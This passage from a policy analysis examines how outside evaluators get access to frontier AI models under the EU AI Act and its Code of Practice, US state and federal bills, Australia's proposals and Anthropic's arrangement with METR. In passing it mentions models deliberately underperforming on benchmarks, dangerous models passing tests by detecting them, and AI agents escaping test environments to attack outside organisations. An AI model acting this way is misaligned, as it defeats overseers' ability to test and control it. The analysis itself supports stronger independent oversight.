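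Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A mandate would also need enough evaluators. If four developers each released six major models a year, and each model needed 20 business days of testing, each type of risk the law covered would require 480 business days of testing a year, or about two evaluations under way at any time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this kind of work full-time.

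## The European Union's rules on access for evaluators

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models, including those behind the large chatbots. Evaluators who do not work for the Commission can rely only on the promises made to them in a separate Code of Practice, which developers can choose whether to sign.

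The Code's rules on evaluators cover models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning models at the frontier of capability that could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, but warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

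### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Commission published the Code in July 2025. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all of it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. A developer that offers its models in the EU without signing must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

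The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has two similarly numbered provisions on outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 covers tests before release, and Measure 3.5 covers access afterwards. The table compares them with the Commission's compulsory power under Article 92 of the Act.

| | Appendix 3.5 (Code) | Measure 3.5 (Code) | Article 92 (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
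| Who tests | Outside evaluators appointed by the developer | Outside evaluators who apply to the developer | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| When | Mainly before release | After release | When the Commission decides, though its reach before release is disputed |
| Access | "Adequate", including internals where appropriate | Best public version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies |
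| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Not specified | Set in the decision |
| Publication | No limit on the developer's delay | Developer can normally delay it by at most 30 business days | No duty to publish results |
| Applies to | Signatories | Signatories | All providers of general-purpose models in the EU |

### Tests before release

Under Appendix 3.4, a company's own evaluation teams need adequate access to the model, which can include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams should also get the system prompt, relevant training data and past results. They need enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

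Appendix 3.5 also commits the company to bring in outside evaluators and to give them adequate resources by the same standard. Because of the words "as appropriate", these evaluators can insist on little. They cannot demand gradients just because the list includes them, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels AL1 to AL3. The 20 business days are also an example of an appropriate period, not a fixed minimum, so a developer that offered four days could argue that the test was unusually simple.

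Some rules apply only when the evaluators are external. These evaluators must have suitable security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without their express permission. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and correct the model's answers to them.

The Code does not guarantee outside evaluators the same access as the company's own staff. But the company must report what access and resources each group received to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The outside evaluators may also report their own access and resources directly to the AI Office, which can use this information to check whether the two groups had equal access.

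A company can skip the outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher. The company must also know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model that is better at hacking but no better at biology would need an outside test only for hacking. However, the benchmark scores come from the company, so if a model deliberately underperformed on them, the exemption could exclude the outside evaluators most likely to notice.

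The other exemption applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the 20 days of testing. The company may then proceed, but it must treat the missing evaluation as a possible source of extra uncertainty. The Code does not specify whether a call counts if its conditions are too poor for any competent evaluator to accept.

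### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to released models, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. They choose the evaluators but must publish the criteria for judging applications. They can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting anyone download the model.

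If the company accepts the Swahili researcher's application, she gets the public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, which would normally be a helpful-only version without a classifier. She can then find out whether the model is able to answer dangerous biology questions in Swahili. But measuring each safeguard separately requires all four combinations of refusal training and classifier, and she has only two: the model with both and the model with neither. She cannot measure which safeguard is weaker in Swahili, though the chain of thought may offer clues. Measure 3.5 does not mention log-probabilities, fine-tuning or activations.

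The measure also contains a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, compared with the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggested. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

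This protection is better than the terms METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI had to approve METR's report. But the 30-day limit applies only to access after release, and Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent for evaluators who test a model before release.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, yet their researcher programmes offer neither the models' raw reasoning nor versions with fewer safeguards. The companies may give such access to evaluators they already work with, but invitation-only access would not satisfy the Code, which requires companies to publish criteria for applicants.

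### Industry's objections to the Code

Industry opposed mandatory external evaluation while the Code was still a draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing. It cites Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It adds that evaluation science is young and there are few qualified assessors, so a mandate would use up limited resources without a clear benefit.

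The paper proposed that the Code encourage, rather than require, outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed additional risks and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors. It also objected to the draft's emphasis on grey-box and white-box access, and suggested more flexible forms of outside help, such as bug bounties and contributions to the developer's own tests.

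The final Code partly matches these wishes. It exempts models that pose no additional risk and companies that cannot find an evaluator, and it requires access to internals only "as appropriate". But it does not exempt a company for having expert staff, which is the right choice, since outsiders are supposed to contribute independence as well as knowledge. That the science is young is also a weak argument against outside evaluators in particular, because a developer's own tests rely on the same science. The shortage of evaluators is a better objection, and the exemption for failed searches only partly answers it, because the company can then release the model without outside testing.

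The paper's legal argument is reasonable. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The difference matters little to OpenAI or Anthropic, which accepted outside evaluation when they signed, but Meta did not sign and could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

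### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider (the Act's word for a developer that supplies a model) obeys the law, but only if the documents and information it has already requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it does not need to have requested information first. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

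The Act specifies little about the form of access beyond mentioning APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 of the regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request. The right-hand column gives examples of what testers could do with each.

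| Access named in the regulation | Possible use |
|---|---|
| APIs | Sample answers, and score them if the API returns log-probabilities |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model, train probes and build steering vectors |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during an interaction | Edit the model's reasoning, as in the o3 experiment |
| Source code | See how the system combines prompts, filters and the model |
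| Hosting infrastructure | Check that the servers run the model the company says they run |
| Internal access, including all levels granted to employees | Use internal versions and tools |

The Commission can ask for access to helpful-only models and classifier switches if the company's employees have it, although the regulation does not mention either by name. This is a legal form of access parity. The Commission can also ask for more, because under the regulation access is "not limited to" what employees have. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a test of ordinary chatbot answers would probably not justify a demand for the model's weights.

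The regulation is less clear about companies that have no helpful-only version. It requires access to a model and its elements but does not expressly require a company to train a new version for the test. With access to the weights, the Commission's experts could try to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning.

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (the number of requests the interface can handle in a given time). These factors can determine whether a test is feasible. Running 30,000 attempts nonstop takes five days at 250 an hour but 125 days at ten an hour, by which time the company may have replaced the model. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

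### Tests that the developer cannot log

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a company to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs could reveal the test questions, and even the times and lengths of the requests could show which ability the Commission was investigating. The Code's rule against storing or analysing evaluators' inputs serves a similar purpose, but evaluators have to trust the company to follow it.

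But logs also protect the developer and the public by helping the company notice if someone copies the weights, uses a helpful-only model for a real attack, or steals an evaluator's password. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did, and an order to disable all logging would rule these out.

The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise. The company could record each connection but not the prompts and answers, while the Commission kept a complete log on its own systems. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep such a log, so it would be sensible for the Commission to commit to keeping one before disabling the company's logging. Otherwise, it might be impossible to reconstruct a test that went wrong.

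### Whom the Commission can appoint

Only the Commission can use the power in Article 92, either with its own staff or through experts it appoints. The Swahili researcher cannot invoke it to get her classifier switch. She could answer a call for experts, but she would then be investigating the Commission's questions and could not disclose confidential information.

Articles 3 and 4 of the regulation govern how the Commission appoints experts. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list for later evaluations or use a public procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain security procedures throughout. A company may submit a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

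To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether it shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. The Commission must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, "or any other provider", over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that had worked only for Anthropic would therefore have to account for that work before it tested an OpenAI model.

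This could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. For an evaluation in January 2027, the Commission would have to look back to at least January 2026. That period includes METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol and the work of Apollo and SecureBio on GPT-6 Astra. The free computing power METR has received might also count as a shared resource.

The regulation requires the Commission to take an expert's contracts into account, but a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The Commission could therefore treat an unpaid agreement on access and secrecy as less serious than a large consulting fee. Its discretion is limited, however, because the AI Act requires these experts to be independent of any AI provider. A cautious official might reject METR simply to avoid a dispute with the company.

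The Code makes this problem worse by committing developers to appoint outside evaluators, since each contract could count against the evaluator when the Commission needs an expert. An organisation that wanted to avoid this would have to turn down work from developers for a year, and would lose recent experience with their models as well as any income. The regulation also lists earlier evaluations for the Commission as a factor to consider, but does not say whether they should help or harm a candidate.

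A strict standard still has advantages. Arthur Andersen's consulting fees from Enron show why a regulator should ask who else pays its auditors. One solution would be for experienced evaluators with recent contracts to publish test methods or train the Commission's staff, while people without such ties run the tests and judge the results. The Commission would then need enough technical staff of its own. In 2025, the leaders of the Code's drafting backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and said that its hiring and pay would have to be more like those of the UK's AISI.

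### From a decision to a test

Suppose a released model always refuses the pathogen question, but the scientific panel suspects that only a classifier keeps it from answering. In January 2027 the panel alerts the AI Office, which consults the AI Board. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The company explains that it has a helpful-only version of the model and that its staff can switch the classifier off.

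The Commission now adopts a decision requesting access, which must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines, and technical means and conditions of access. In this case the Commission asks for the standard and helpful-only versions, each with the classifier on and off, and the raw chain of thought. It sets a deadline of ten business days, requires an API that can handle 250 attempts an hour and orders the company not to record the prompts.

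Meanwhile the Commission appoints two members of the scientific panel as its experts. The company complains that one of them advised a competitor. The Commission examines the complaint and replaces that expert because the consulting contract is recent and well paid.

Once the interface works, the experts make 300 attempts on the standard model with the classifier off. They then run 300 dangerous answers from the helpful-only version through the classifier. At 250 attempts an hour, both tests take less than three hours. If the standard model answers freely but the classifier catches everything, the panel was right that the public depends on the classifier alone. The experts can spend the next five days making 30,000 attempts against the complete product to check that the safeguards work as well together as the separate results suggest.

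The Commission can use the results to demand that the company reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Outside researchers might never see the results, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish them.

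If the company cannot meet the deadline, it can ask for more time before then and give its reasons. If it refuses access, it risks a fine under Article 101 of the Act. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

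A fine would take time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must have initial evidence that the company has broken the law and show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to provide access could count as that evidence, but the Commission would still have to show urgency.

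### Models that are not yet on the market

The hypothetical model was already public. It is less certain that the Commission could demand the same access before a release, when a discovery would be most useful. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not say so.

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The limits of this exemption became important after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Legal experts doubted that the Act applied to those incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become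 applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have trouble using Article 92 to prevent one. Its power to keep a model off the market suggests that it expects to intervene before some releases, but using that power requires initial evidence of an infringement. The EU therefore relies mainly on the Code, and on the developers that have signed it, for routine tests before release.

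### Requests up to December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had issued an access decision under Article 92, but it had sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. The AI Office asked developers about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models, among other things. Virkkunen confirmed this first use of the new powers but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

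In September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The same month, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. ENISA does not enforce these parts of the AI Act, so its access is not evidence that the Commission has used Article 92.

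On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Access to a model would not provide that view, since it cannot show how many earlier tests went wrong. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. Access would be more useful there, because experts could investigate the reports directly using the raw reasoning and activations.

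*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories wanted the EU to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The newsletter, dated 24 November, mentions no evaluation under Article 92. However, the Commission does not have to announce an access decision, so it could have made one without the public knowing.

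The law partly explains the Commission's caution. Before it can evaluate a model to check compliance, it must find the company's information insufficient, and in November it was still analysing the answers to its first requests. But it could already have used the systemic-risk route, which has no such condition. A first access decision would test whether the AI Office can find independent experts and run demanding evaluations, and whether a developer would challenge the request in court.

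## Laws, bills and pledges in the United States and Australia

The European Commission can demand a model's weights and the versions its developer's staff use internally. As of early December 2026, no published American law gave a regulator or an outside tester a comparable right. A bill in Congress would create one, Illinois will require yearly audits, and the largest developers have made voluntary pledges.

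| Measure | Who gets access | Access to what | When | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Senate) | Energy Department, plus third parties where feasible | Code, training data, weights and other materials, on request | From the start of training | At least $1 million a day, and no deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Independent verification organisations | — | — | — |
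| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials needed for a compliance audit | Once a year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (laws) | No outside tester | Nothing | — | No access duty to breach |
| California SB 813, AB 1405 (laws, still being set up) | No outside tester, but the state will approve and register them | Nothing | — | No access duty to breach |
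| California's November 2026 recommendations | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | Independent safety testing, interface unspecified | Training, development and deployment | — |
| Australia's 2024 guardrails proposal | Whoever assesses conformity, possibly the developer | Records and test results | — | — |
| White House accord (voluntary) | One external auditor or evaluator | Safety practices | — | None |
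| Anthropic's arrangement with METR (voluntary) | Six METR employees | Internal systems, with exceptions | Continuing | None in law |

(A dash means unspecified or unknown.)

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill that comes closest to the Commission's power is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the materials needed to run it. These could include a model's code, training data, weights and architecture details.

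The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The duty applies once a company takes steps to begin such a training run. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit.

With the weights, the department's testers could run the deepest tests on a model that refuses the pathogen question, without the developer watching. But they would need servers that can run a frontier model, and the model's weights don't include the classifier. The bill also lists a system's "interface engine or other implementation", which might cover the classifier, but it doesn't define the phrase. The bill doesn't mention an API, which would let the developer keep the weights on its own servers.

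Developers could not deploy a covered system unless they took part in testing and supplied the required materials, but the model would not have to pass any test. If the department found that a model gave full instructions for making a pathogen, it would describe the risk in a formal report to the developer, who could still release the model. The bill also sets no deadline for a test, so it is unclear whether a developer that has supplied everything must wait for the results before deploying.

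Independent testers might gain access through a clause that requires the department to arrange classified third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". An organisation such as METR could then test a model in great depth but be unable to publish its findings. The Swahili researcher would get no access. The bill could also make voluntary testing harder, because its definition of deployment includes providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer" and, unlike the Illinois law, it has no exception for evaluators.

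The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, its two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A draft from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with the same headings as the bill's main provisions, which suggests the idea has support beyond its sponsors. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

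### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois General Assembly's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The audit rule applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

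The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. A working model may or may not count as "materials". Even if it does, the auditor needs only enough access to decide whether the developer kept to the law and its own framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest because it doesn't evaluate a model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

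A developer might commit in its framework to testing every new model on dangerous biology with the classifiers off. The auditor can ask for the test report, check its date and confirm the settings. But the developer can still pass the audit if its staff prompted the model badly and it scored far below its real ability. The auditor would have to run the helpful-only version to discover the mistake, and the developer could reply that reading the report was enough to check compliance.

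The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. An auditor reading documents could tolerate those limits, but they would seriously hinder one analysing 30,000 answers.

Under the Illinois Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a developer fails to have the required audit performed. The Act doesn't list withholding materials as a separate violation, so to penalize it the Attorney General would have to argue that an incomplete audit was not the audit the law requires. By comparison, Hawley and Blumenthal propose a minimum penalty of $1 million per day.

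The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It must explain its redactions, but the Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted copy. Because the audit is annual, a developer could release several models between audits.

External testers may gain more from another part of the Act, which makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company wrote that outside evaluators would receive a helpful-only version 20 business days before each launch, it could be fined for providing it only four business days before. But the Act doesn't require any company to make that promise, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules give companies a reason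 to keep their frameworks vague. The NYU centre similarly thinks the audit will serve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, opposed the bill, arguing that it would penalise companies for not having a frontier safety audit when such audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The NYU centre answers that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them. A better answer is that the Illinois audit doesn't need much new science, because comparing a company's records with its written promises is ordinary auditing. NetChoice's objection would carry more weight against a law that made auditors certify that a model was safe.

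### California and New York

The frontier safety laws of California and New York resemble the Illinois law but lack its audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed this emerging framework as the basis for a national standard. The Illinois law requires a large developer that releases a model to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the developer may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

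California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what counts as a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Akerman, writing before Illinois signed its bill, neither state has a clear mechanism for checking that developers follow their own frameworks.

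*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. The paper concedes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. But without access to the models, even a well-staffed state agency would have to rely mainly on a company's own documents to verify its claims.

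In September 2026, California passed two laws that should increase the supply of qualified testers. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Neither law requires developers to give anyone access, so a state-approved verifier could still have only an ordinary API key.

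### What California's experts recommended

The same month, after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations, Newsom ordered a review of the state's safety laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals he wanted examined, including one to make frontier companies house a verification organisation in their labs.

Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman had advised on them as outside experts. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

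CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license the auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lost their independence or expertise. The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. An auditor who didn't depend on the developer for the next job would find it easier to complain about poor access.

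These recommendations would fix two weaknesses of the Illinois law, because testing would begin before release and the developer might no longer choose the tester. They leave open what access the tester would get. "Independent safety testing" could mean testing the standard and helpful-only models with the classifiers on and off, or sending questions to the public product. The experts also propose letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That would be a strong power over a model already known to be dangerous, but it is too drastic to use against a company that merely refuses to provide log-probabilities.

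The recommendations do not bind developers yet. California's legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and any that pass will need the signature of Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

### Federal bills that could replace the state laws

Congress may overtake the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that they later split into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies that train the most capable models to undergo review by independent verification organisations. According to DLA Piper, the original draft would require the federal government to license these organisations and would require developers to retain them, so each developer would still choose and pay its reviewer.

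For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The effect on outside testers would depend on whether federal reviewers had to test the models, which would be a stronger duty than Illinois imposes, or only read documents, in which case California could not require anything deeper. Illinois lets companies follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

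Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined bill in December. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have since introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to want action on AI, but that it is still unclear what Congress will do and the states may move faster. Virginia is already studying whether to set up its own system of verification organisations.

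The federal government may also have more influence over releases than its published laws give it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the Trump administration uses an undisclosed framework to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. The administration handed over 132 pages of records after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued, but Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks almost nobody knows what the framework contains. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it gives government testers more access than developers would have offered anyway.

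### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024, Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models, keep records that let third parties check compliance, and undergo conformity assessments. The developer, a third party or a regulator could have carried out those assessments. An outside assessor would therefore have had a right to see records, much as in Illinois, but no express right to a non-public interface.

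In December 2025, Australia's National AI Plan moved away from stand-alone guardrails and towards relying on existing laws. It also announced an AI Safety Institute. Unless Parliament gives the institute its own powers, it can test only what developers agree to give it access to, like the UK's AISI.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than any of the American state laws require. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

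METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted. These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's approval of the whole report. They were hard to get. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and one of its sources said Anthropic had only recently become more open in the talks.

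Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio) | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is closer to an audit of documents than to red teaming. Anthropic has said only that it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

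METR's tier comes close to access parity, but the exception for architecture could matter. If Anthropic built a model with a looped design like GPT-6 Astra's, an evaluator who couldn't see the architecture might not know how much of the model's thinking was missing from its written reasoning. Anthropic makes the exception because evaluators may also work for competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. METR also keeps the team separate, so even its researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

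Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law stops it from ending the arrangement when the agreement allows. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

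UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* mentions that OpenAI promised a similar approach, but by early December there was no public sign that OpenAI had given embedded evaluators comparable access.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that President Trump unveiled after meeting them. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported.

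A company could keep this promise by hiring one firm to review its procedures. The reported pledge doesn't mention testing a model, let alone access to a helpful-only version or raw reasoning, and it lets the company choose the evaluator. Anthropic's arrangement with METR probably satisfies the pledge easily.

The signatories called their commitments "morally binding". At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal dismissed the pledge as unenforceable because companies could stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). At the same hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public disclosure about models' abilities, incidents and how well safeguards work. Disclosure would at least let outsiders see which signatories had hired an evaluator and what the evaluator was allowed to do.

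### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have agreed to let evaluators in. It raises the concern that even an evaluator with an employee's laptop may learn little.

An evaluator can have access to a model and still get little evidence from a passed evaluation. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and safe models pass 95% of the time. If dangerous models also pass 80% of the time, perhaps because they detect the test, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.6%. If only 10% of dangerous models pass a better evaluation, a pass lowers that probability to 1.2%. Deeper access is valuable to the extent that it helps evaluators catch dangerous models that would otherwise pass.

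The o3 experiment suggests that it can do that, but it doesn't always. METR had deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't give a robust figure for its time horizon. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testers move from single models to complete systems and groups of agents, because more sources of variation affect them.

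This is a good argument against treating access as proof of safety, and against a law that requires access but ignores the quality of the tests. But it is a poor reason to withhold access, since an evaluator who can't edit the reasoning or switch off the classifier has fewer ways to improve a weak test. Outsiders also need to see how the evaluator worked. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that the limits on access be public.

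### The case for voluntary arrangements

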